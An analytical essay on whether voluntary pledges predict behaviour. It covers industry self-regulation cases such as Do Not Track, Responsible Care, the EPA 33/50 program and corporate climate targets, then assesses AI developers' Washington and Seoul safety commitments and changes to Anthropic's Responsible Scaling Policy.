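Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent each website a request not to track the user. It worked only if companies chose to obey the request. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of American advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event that its members would do so. The White House said the companies behind the promise delivered nearly 90% of ads based on people's browsing. Because the promise covered almost the whole industry, nobody could use it to predict which companies would keep it.

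The alliance had promised to respect a choice made by the user. A few months later, Microsoft announced that its next browser would turn the setting on by default. In October 2012 the alliance said its members did not have to obey signals set by a browser maker. In 2013 it left the group drafting the technical standard. That group closed in 2019 without getting the industry to adopt a standard, and Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year.

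Most websites ignored the signal even when users had switched it on themselves, although advertisers could fairly object that Microsoft had changed the terms. The industry had made its promise when few people used the setting and obeying it would have cost little. Microsoft's decision threatened to make obeying it expensive, and the promise was a poor predictor of what advertisers did then.

### Responsible Care

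The US chemical industry launched its Responsible Care program in 1989, after public opinion of the industry had worsened for a decade. The 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, did the most damage to the industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continuing cuts in waste but let each company decide how large those cuts would be. Companies graded their own progress, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short by the time two researchers examined the results.

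King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry, about 1,500 firms in all, from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic emissions that US factories must report by law. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

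Members were dirtier than non-members at the start and improved less. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members cut theirs only about 2 points faster. The difference held when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Members also made less progress relative to their industries, the study's other measure, but that gap was not statistically significant under the same control. King and Lenox concluded that the program probably hadn't helped members improve faster, and were more cautious about whether it had slowed them down.

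Adverse selection explains less about the chemical industry's program than it does about TRUSTe. A chemical company could not stay in the trade association without adopting the program, so most of the dirty firms were in the program because they already belonged to the association. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms to join later.

They suspected instead that membership concealed poor conduct by making careful and careless firms look alike. The program may even have changed non-members' conduct rather than members', by drawing public attention to companies outside it. Or members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programs often have third parties check compliance, which Responsible Care did not require in the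 years studied.

### Whether the 33/50 program cut pollution

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined (Vidovic and Khanna 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*). The EPA offered them publicity and certificates for taking part. They had no individual targets and faced no penalty for dropping out. The agency announced that the country had reached the 50% goal a year early.

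Much of the decline was unrelated to the pledges. A 1994 review by Congress's auditors, cited in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2007), found that 40% of the reductions the EPA had counted as progress took place before the program began and 25% came from non-participants. An international treaty was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, a preliminary draft by Bi and Khanna (2008), reports that releases of those two fell by 86% during the program and releases of the other 15 by 40%. Since the two made up about 14% of the 1988 total, they account for roughly a quarter of the decline.

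Economists still disagree about whether joining the EPA's 33/50 Program made a difference. Madhu Khanna and Damon (1999) found an effect in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, but Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) found none in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* Both Khannas later used data on individual plants and reached the same conclusions as before, Neha with Vidovic in 2011 and Madhu with Bi in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012).

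| Study | Comparison | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon, 1999 | Chemical companies in and outside the program | 1991–93 | Joining significantly reduced releases |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2007 | Invited companies from 19 industry groups | 1991–95 | Releases fell because of an independent trend |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2011 | 2,034 plants of 197 companies that had joined, some of which also signed up individually | 1991–95 | Signing up made no difference |
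| Bi and Khanna, 2012 | Plants that signed up and plants that did not | 1988–95 | Releases fell significantly faster at plants that signed up |

The magazine Resources (2007) reviewed several voluntary programs and reported the largest effect, 28%, for 33/50. The energy and climate programs had effects below 10%, typically about 5%. But the review also mentions a study that excluded the two ozone-damaging chemicals in 33/50 and found higher emissions among participants.

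Part of the disagreement concerns cuts made before 1991. The EPA measured progress from 1988, so a company that had already cut its releases could join and take credit for those cuts. Such a company's pledge reflected what it was already doing. According to Bi and Khanna's draft, the effect that Khanna and Damon had found disappeared once Vidovic and Khanna accounted for the earlier cuts and for changes common to all firms.

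The studies also differ in which plants they count as participants. In the draft's sample, participating companies owned 5,832 plants, but only 1,033 of those had signed up. Counting every plant of a participating company dilutes any effect at the plants that made the commitment, and Bi and Khanna's published paper finds a weaker effect when it uses company-level data. The 2011 comparison included only plants whose companies had joined, so if a company cut releases everywhere, the plants that signed up would not stand out.

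A plant's own commitment probably predicted somewhat faster cuts, while a company's name on the EPA's list was a weaker predictor. The evidence that the commitment caused the cuts is weaker. Still, Khanna and Damon found that joining reduced companies' current return on investment, which suggests that some of them spent significant money on it.

Brouhle and colleagues studied a program that more closely resembles an early compliance pledge, because its members expected a new rule. In 1995 the EPA proposed strict limits on wastewater from metal finishing, the trade of plating and coating metal parts. Three years later it launched a voluntary program with the industry. The 550 plants that eventually joined committed to goals for 2002 that included halving the metals they released to air and water. Brouhle and colleagues found no robust evidence that participants reduced their emissions more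 than other plants. Both groups cut more where the threat of regulation was greater.

The final rule, signed in 2003, exempted the industry, so nobody can test how the plants that pledged would have behaved under it. Brouhle and colleagues also describe an undemanding pledge. German industry promised to cut energy use by 20% by 2005, which required a reduction of 1.3% a year, but its emissions had already been falling by 2.3% a year since 1970.

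### Early and late joiners

When a firm joins a program may be more informative than whether it joins. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied Climate Challenge, a US program in which electric utilities promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Early joiners were more likely to take substantive action, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. Delmas and Montes-Sancho attribute this difference to the pressures on each group.

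Bi and Khanna's draft similarly reports that plants that joined the 33/50 program in 1991 made the largest cuts, while later joiners did not reduce releases significantly more than plants that never joined. However, the EPA first invited the 600 companies with the highest releases, so the early group also had the most to cut. TRUSTe's membership also worsened over time, but King and Lenox found no such change in Responsible Care.

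A likely reason is that early joiners take on the work before anyone knows whether the program will earn them any credit. Once the program has a good reputation, newcomers can benefit from it without doing much, and staying out may start to look suspicious. A likelihood ratio calculated from all members would then understate the strength of an early pledge as evidence and overstate that of a late one.

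### Climate targets that expired in 2020

Companies choose their own climate targets and deadlines. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms with targets due in 2020, using data from CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' environmental reports. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

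By the firms' own account, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets before reaching them. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair, whose 2020 target disappeared from its financial statements. Finnair had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

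Firms sometimes replaced a target with a more ambitious one, so some of the missing targets were probably not failures. Jiang and colleagues checked the reported emissions of firms that had dropped targets for an absolute cut, and found that 63% would have missed them. If the same share applied to all 320 firms that dropped targets, the total that fell short would be about 290 of the 1,041 firms (28%), more than three times the number that reported a miss. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the dropped targets, since only 15% of these firms dropped theirs in 2020.

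The missed targets received little attention. The media reported the failures of only three of the 88 firms that missed, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had acknowledged the miss in their own sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found 78 such reports from the firms that missed, and only 26 acknowledged it. They found no media coverage of the targets that disappeared. They also found no significant effect of missing a target on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of news coverage, although announcing a target had improved both the ratings and the tone of coverage.

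Investors may have penalized FedEx and Kraft Heinz for their candor. In the days around the news reports, the companies' shares fell about 4% and 6% relative to their expected performance, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but companies had a similar reason not to disclose control weaknesses under Sarbanes-Oxley.

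This study compares firms that kept their targets with firms that did not, but has no matching group without targets, so it can't show whether setting a target changed what firms did. The firms with 2020 targets had better environmental performance than others reporting to CDP, which is the reverse of the TRUSTe pattern. For many of them, the target probably revealed a plan they already had. Firms that quietly dropped a target were hiding a likely miss. They were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years, so yearly progress figures were a useful warning.

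Firms that were later to set targets tended to have worse environmental performance, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that some had seen how few consequences there were for missing a target. Targets have since become so common among the largest companies that having one does little to set a firm apart. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a target in 2025, compared with 34% in the broader Russell 3000.

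## AI companies' commitments in Washington (2023) and Seoul (2024)

Like corporate climate targets, AI developers' safety commitments were voluntary, and no regulator could penalize a company for breaking them. In 2023 developers promised the White House they would adopt a range of safety practices. In Seoul a year later, many of them promised to publish a policy on dangerous models by a fixed date and to hold back any model they could not make safe enough. Almost all the leading American developers signed, so there are few non-signers to compare them with.

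### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards
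- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to label AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can do, where they fall short and how they performed in safety tests
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
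- support the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about the technology

The July commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that never built one could argue that it had no obligations. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the commitments did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. The White House also did not set up any way to check what the companies did.

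The Seoul commitments of May 2024 did address whether to release a model. Nine of the sixteen original signers had already made the Washington commitments. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. A safety framework is a policy on which model capabilities or risks trigger which tests and safeguards. It had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not do this promised not to develop or deploy the model. Under the commitments, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".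 Companies could change their approach later but had to explain publicly why.

### How researchers scored the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues examined what the 16 signers had done by the end of 2024 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. For each indicator, a company got one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the passage describes, and zero if not. They read blog posts, technical reports and company policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They did not use leaks, news reports or outside analyses.

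Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving 480 scores. They agreed on 363 (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two people scoring at random would agree half the time, so the scores depended a good deal on judgment. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as the promise of "protecting children".

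Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in their published abstract and 53% in their tables. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30 points). Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labeling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
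| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

The paper's headline findings are the 17% score for securing model weights and the eleven companies that scored zero, but its tables show 23% and ten zeros. The figures differ because Palantir gets full marks by default in the tables, as it does not develop frontier models, but is counted among the zeros in the text. No company with frontier weights to protect earned all three points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each.

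Default points also explain much of the 92% score for labeling. Eight companies had no model that generates sound or images, so they received full marks by default. Without those points and Palantir's, the companies earned about half of the remaining points.

### One promise, from wording to score

The companies promised to "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders who report security flaws. Wang and colleagues used this promise almost word for word as an indicator, then looked for a company document confirming that the bounty covered the company's AI.

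Adobe earned the point because it had extended its bounty program to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce got zero because it did not specify that its bounty program, which was aimed at AI-powered cyberattacks, covered its own AI systems. Salesforce had publicly cited that program as evidence that it was keeping its commitment. Seven of the 16 companies earned the point, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

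A year after the first commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models. The programs at Google, Meta and Microsoft excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a bounty with such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment" because the commitment is so loosely worded.

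A point on this indicator therefore means that the company documented a bounty program covering its AI in some way. The program may still offer no reward for discovering that a model will help build a weapon.

### Whether the scores measure disclosure or conduct

The main objection to the scoring is that companies never promised to publish evidence for most of these commitments. A score of zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their data allow a partial test.

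Public reporting is the only commitment that a company breaks simply by not publishing. Low scores on it therefore count as failures even if companies did good work they were reluctant to publicize, and the scores are not especially high. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations and only five published the results of adversarial tests. The commitment let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, and a few signers hardly develop models, but these exceptions can't plausibly account for all of the eleven that didn't publish each type of result.

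The objection is much stronger for model weights, because describing security in detail can help a thief, so a careful company might say little. Meta scored zero, but it gives away the weights of some of its most advanced models, and the promise covered only unreleased ones. The 17% score is therefore poor evidence that companies protect their weights badly, though it is good evidence that outsiders cannot tell how well they protect them.

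Relying on companies' documents can also make scores too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, but it had rushed its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, through in one week, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. A whistleblower told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

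Journalists at MIT Technology Review instead asked the seven original signers what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting. The two methods gave broadly similar results, but both depend on what companies chose to reveal.

The researchers counted anything a company had done since the start of 2023, including work done before it signed, and scored no companies that had declined to sign. The scores therefore would not show what the commitments achieved, even if they measured conduct perfectly. Without non-signers, there is also no way to calculate a likelihood ratio for the pledge itself.

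### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The promise to publish a framework is much easier to check. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed that 12 of the 20 signers had published one.

| | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Original sixteen | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
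| Later joiners | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM and Samsung had partly complied. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance but had not included a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Between eight and ten of the original sixteen companies appear to have published by the deadline or soon after. An entry that METR dated February 8, 2025, two days before the deadline, lists eight of them, but not Cohere or Naver. METR may have edited the entry later and does not present the list as complete.

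The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for AI safety, graded the sixteen original signers nine days after the deadline. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. Six original signers also still had no framework that December. If they are the same six, no company that missed the deadline caught up in the next ten months. Over-optimistic companies would have published their frameworks late, as Buehler and colleagues' students finished their theses late. A company that still has nothing after ten months has more likely given the promise a low priority.

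At least two of them still had no framework in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until early June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published one. They were then almost 16 months late.

The tally of published policies overstates what the Seoul summit achieved, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published theirs before signing. Of the other 13 original signers, seven (54%) went on to publish one. Some of those seven might have done so anyway, since governments were already discussing laws that would require such policies.

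### What the frameworks contain

A company could publish on time and still break most of its promise, because the Seoul text also specified what a framework should include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of the 12 documents contained which elements. Combining its lists shows how many companies had covered the central parts of the commitment:

| By December 2025 the company had ... | Companies, out of 20 |
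|---|---|
| published a framework | 12 |
| and included capability thresholds | 9 |
| and set conditions for halting deployment | 8 |
| and set conditions for halting development | 6 |

The six are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The count may be slightly too strict, because the Seoul text also allowed thresholds based on estimated risk instead of capability. The Midas Project also concluded that six of the original sixteen had met every component by February 2025, but it judged that Meta fell short. Outside graders can interpret the same commitment differently, even when they only have to judge a document.

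METR recorded whether each element was present but did not assess its quality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

Those industries have had decades to develop their practices, so low marks alone do not show that AI companies broke a promise. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks. Most companies could therefore have written a far stronger document by copying their competitors. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal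 auditors.

Some of the weaknesses do conflict with the Seoul text. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds depend on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often cannot determine whether a company has kept its commitments, although the signers had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether their thresholds were breached. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, despite promising to explain such changes.

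Companies continue to change their frameworks, so a tally of published documents can become outdated even if no company withdraws one. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the first from September 2023. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. All four were among the six companies whose frameworks had covered every element in the table.

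### Whether companies obey their frameworks

It is harder to establish whether a company follows its framework than what the framework contains. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented theirs by mid-2026, while Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were still implementing theirs. Anthropic's entry relies on the company's own answer to a survey. That answer is much like the claims of readiness that companies made before the GDPR, except that it is attributed to a named company.

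To check a company's compliance, outsiders would need to know whether it ran the promised tests before release, whether the results crossed a threshold, and whether it then delayed the model until safeguards were in place. They usually have only the company's account of the first two. The promise not to proceed is also conditional, so a company that has never judged its model too dangerous has not had to act on that promise. A company that releases many models without a pause may have careful safeguards, or it may have thresholds that it would never admit to crossing.

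### The newest grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is among the broadest recent comparisons of AI companies' safety practices. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including safety tests, protection for whistleblowers and real-world harms. Seven outside experts graded each company on six subjects, and the institute averaged their grades. The best possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Made the Washington commitments | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Overall grade |
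|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | July 2023, as Google | Yes, as Google | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | F (0.33) |

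The seven companies that signed in Seoul scored an average of 1.45, compared with 0.67 for the two that did not. But there is a large overlap between the groups. Alibaba, which did not sign, scored about the same as Z.ai and higher than xAI and Mistral, which both signed. The comparison also slightly favors signers because signing is one of the 37 indicators.

xAI is a useful test of what publication reveals. It kept its promise to publish a framework, and METR credited the document with both thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. The institute's reviewers nevertheless found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

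The grades also have weaknesses. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and much of their evidence came from the companies' publications. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators rewards endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which a company could reject and still run careful tests. Even so, the ranking resembles the earlier one by Wang and colleagues, who also placed Anthropic and OpenAI above Google, and Google above Meta.

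The institute concludes that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this mostly on a contrast between what executives say about safety and how their companies sell products and lobby on legislation. Lobbying against a safety law does not prove that a company neglects safety, so the contrast is weaker evidence than a failed test would be. The small differences between signers and non-signers at the bottom of the table support the conclusion more directly.

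### Early and late signers

The seven companies that signed the Washington commitments in July 2023 averaged 69% in the scoring by Wang and colleagues, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. A similar pattern appeared among American utilities in the Climate Challenge program, where early members were more likely to take substantive action.

Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the two months between the signings can hardly explain a gap of 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better than the second's. Red-teaming a model for biological risks, for example, makes more sense for OpenAI than for Adobe.

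Inflection's result supports this explanation. It signed in July but scored only 37%, below the average for the September group. The other six July signers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and all scored at least 67%. No company outside the association scored above 53%. Membership helped companies earn points for sharing information, but excluding the two indicators that measure this narrows the gap between July and September signers only to about 22 points. Signing early therefore seems to have been a better sign that a company was a leading developer than that it was especially sincere.

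Joining the Seoul commitments early made little difference to whether a company published a framework. Ten of the sixteen original signers had published one by December 2025 (63%), compared with two of the four that joined later (50%). If one more of those four had published, the later group would have had the higher rate. Leaving out the three companies that had published before the summit lowers the original group's rate to 54%.

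Whether a company had signed the Washington commitments in July 2023 predicted whether it would publish a framework better than when it signed the Seoul commitments did. All seven Washington signers also signed the Seoul commitments, and six of them published a framework (86%), compared with six of the other 13 Seoul signers (46%). Half of the 12 companies that published a framework had signed in Washington, compared with one of the eight that did not publish, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. With so few companies, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

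Companies that had done better on their Washington commitments also published stronger frameworks after Seoul. Ten companies made both sets of promises, so their signatures alone could not have told them apart. The six that scored at least 67% on the Washington commitments all published frameworks with capability thresholds. Of the four that scored 53% or less, Cohere and Nvidia published frameworks without such thresholds, and IBM and Inflection published none. Companies with the staff to write detailed policies do better on both measures, so the pattern is better evidence about what a company will publish than about how it will treat a dangerous model.

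## Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks when commitments became costly

A company can promise to hold back a dangerous model without giving anything up until it has one. Between 2023 and 2026, some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety promises began to require delay, computing power or a commercial sacrifice. Anthropic published each new version of its policy with a list of changes, so outsiders can compare what it had promised at any date with what it did.

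### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had a safety framework. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's promises as "if-then commitments". If a model exceeded a certain capability level, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about models that would need them.

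Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic later described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless measures kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version, in October 2024, was much easier to invoke, because it let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. From 2024 the promise depended on what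 competitors did, but the clause was in a footnote and many people took the promise to be binding.

### The safeguards that arrived

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. The company says it often couldn't determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that in such cases it introduced the safeguards as a precaution. This is the strongest evidence that the 2023 policy predicted Anthropic's later behavior, because the company kept its promise twenty months after making it, when it could easily have used the unclear test results as an excuse for delay.

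Anthropic had relaxed its requirements shortly before it activated ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, saying the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. In the same month that it activated ASL-3, it decided that the security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Previously the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come through jailbreaks. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic's compliance is less impressive because it had just relaxed the standard.

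The safeguards also had an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier and disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders would have struggled to discover the gap. Anthropic (2026) also records smaller lapses that it admitted in October 2024. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

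### What version 3.0 removed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that the risks are acceptable | No longer a threshold |
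| AI that doubles the pace of progress | A second, higher threshold | The only threshold for AI research |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also retained a promise to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the old arrangement, in which Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and tightens them if competitors are careful or far behind.

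Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

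Anthropic also said it changed its policy because its tests were too ambiguous to persuade governments or competitors that a model had reached a threshold, and because the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. It said the highest security level described by the research institute RAND was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Williams and Freund, the company also thought the old policy discouraged candor, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force it to add very costly safeguards or pause. US executives had a similar reason not to report weak financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley.

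The timing makes these reasons look less impartial. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it abolished that threshold and the requirement to make a written case if a model crossed it. However, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

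Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive. They worry that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer attract the same scrutiny. They also worry that other companies might weaken their promises without adding transparency. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they consider an honest policy better than a promise the company would not keep. They welcome the risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

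Four more versions followed by July 2026:

- Version 3.1 (April) clarified the threshold for AI research and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.
- Version 3.2 (April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (May) redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
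- Version 3.4 (July) redefined the threshold for AI research again. It also guaranteed the fully unredacted risk reports to only 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff.

Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight, so not all of these changes weakened the policy. But anyone trying to hold Anthropic to its threshold for AI research had to work with three definitions in less than five months.

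### Whether Anthropic kept the new promises

Anthropic has published its risk reports on time. It released the first with version 3.0 and the second, which is 186 pages long, on August 14, ten days before the six-month limit. The next is due by mid-February 2027.

The reports' reliability is harder to judge. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The section relied partly on a survey about how people used the models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

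The August report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it wrote that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated from one of the private version's leading indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

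In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report had therefore understated the acceleration by leaving out much of the company's doubt. Its wording was not false, since it matched the central estimate, but a reader would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic believed.

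METR's broader study estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

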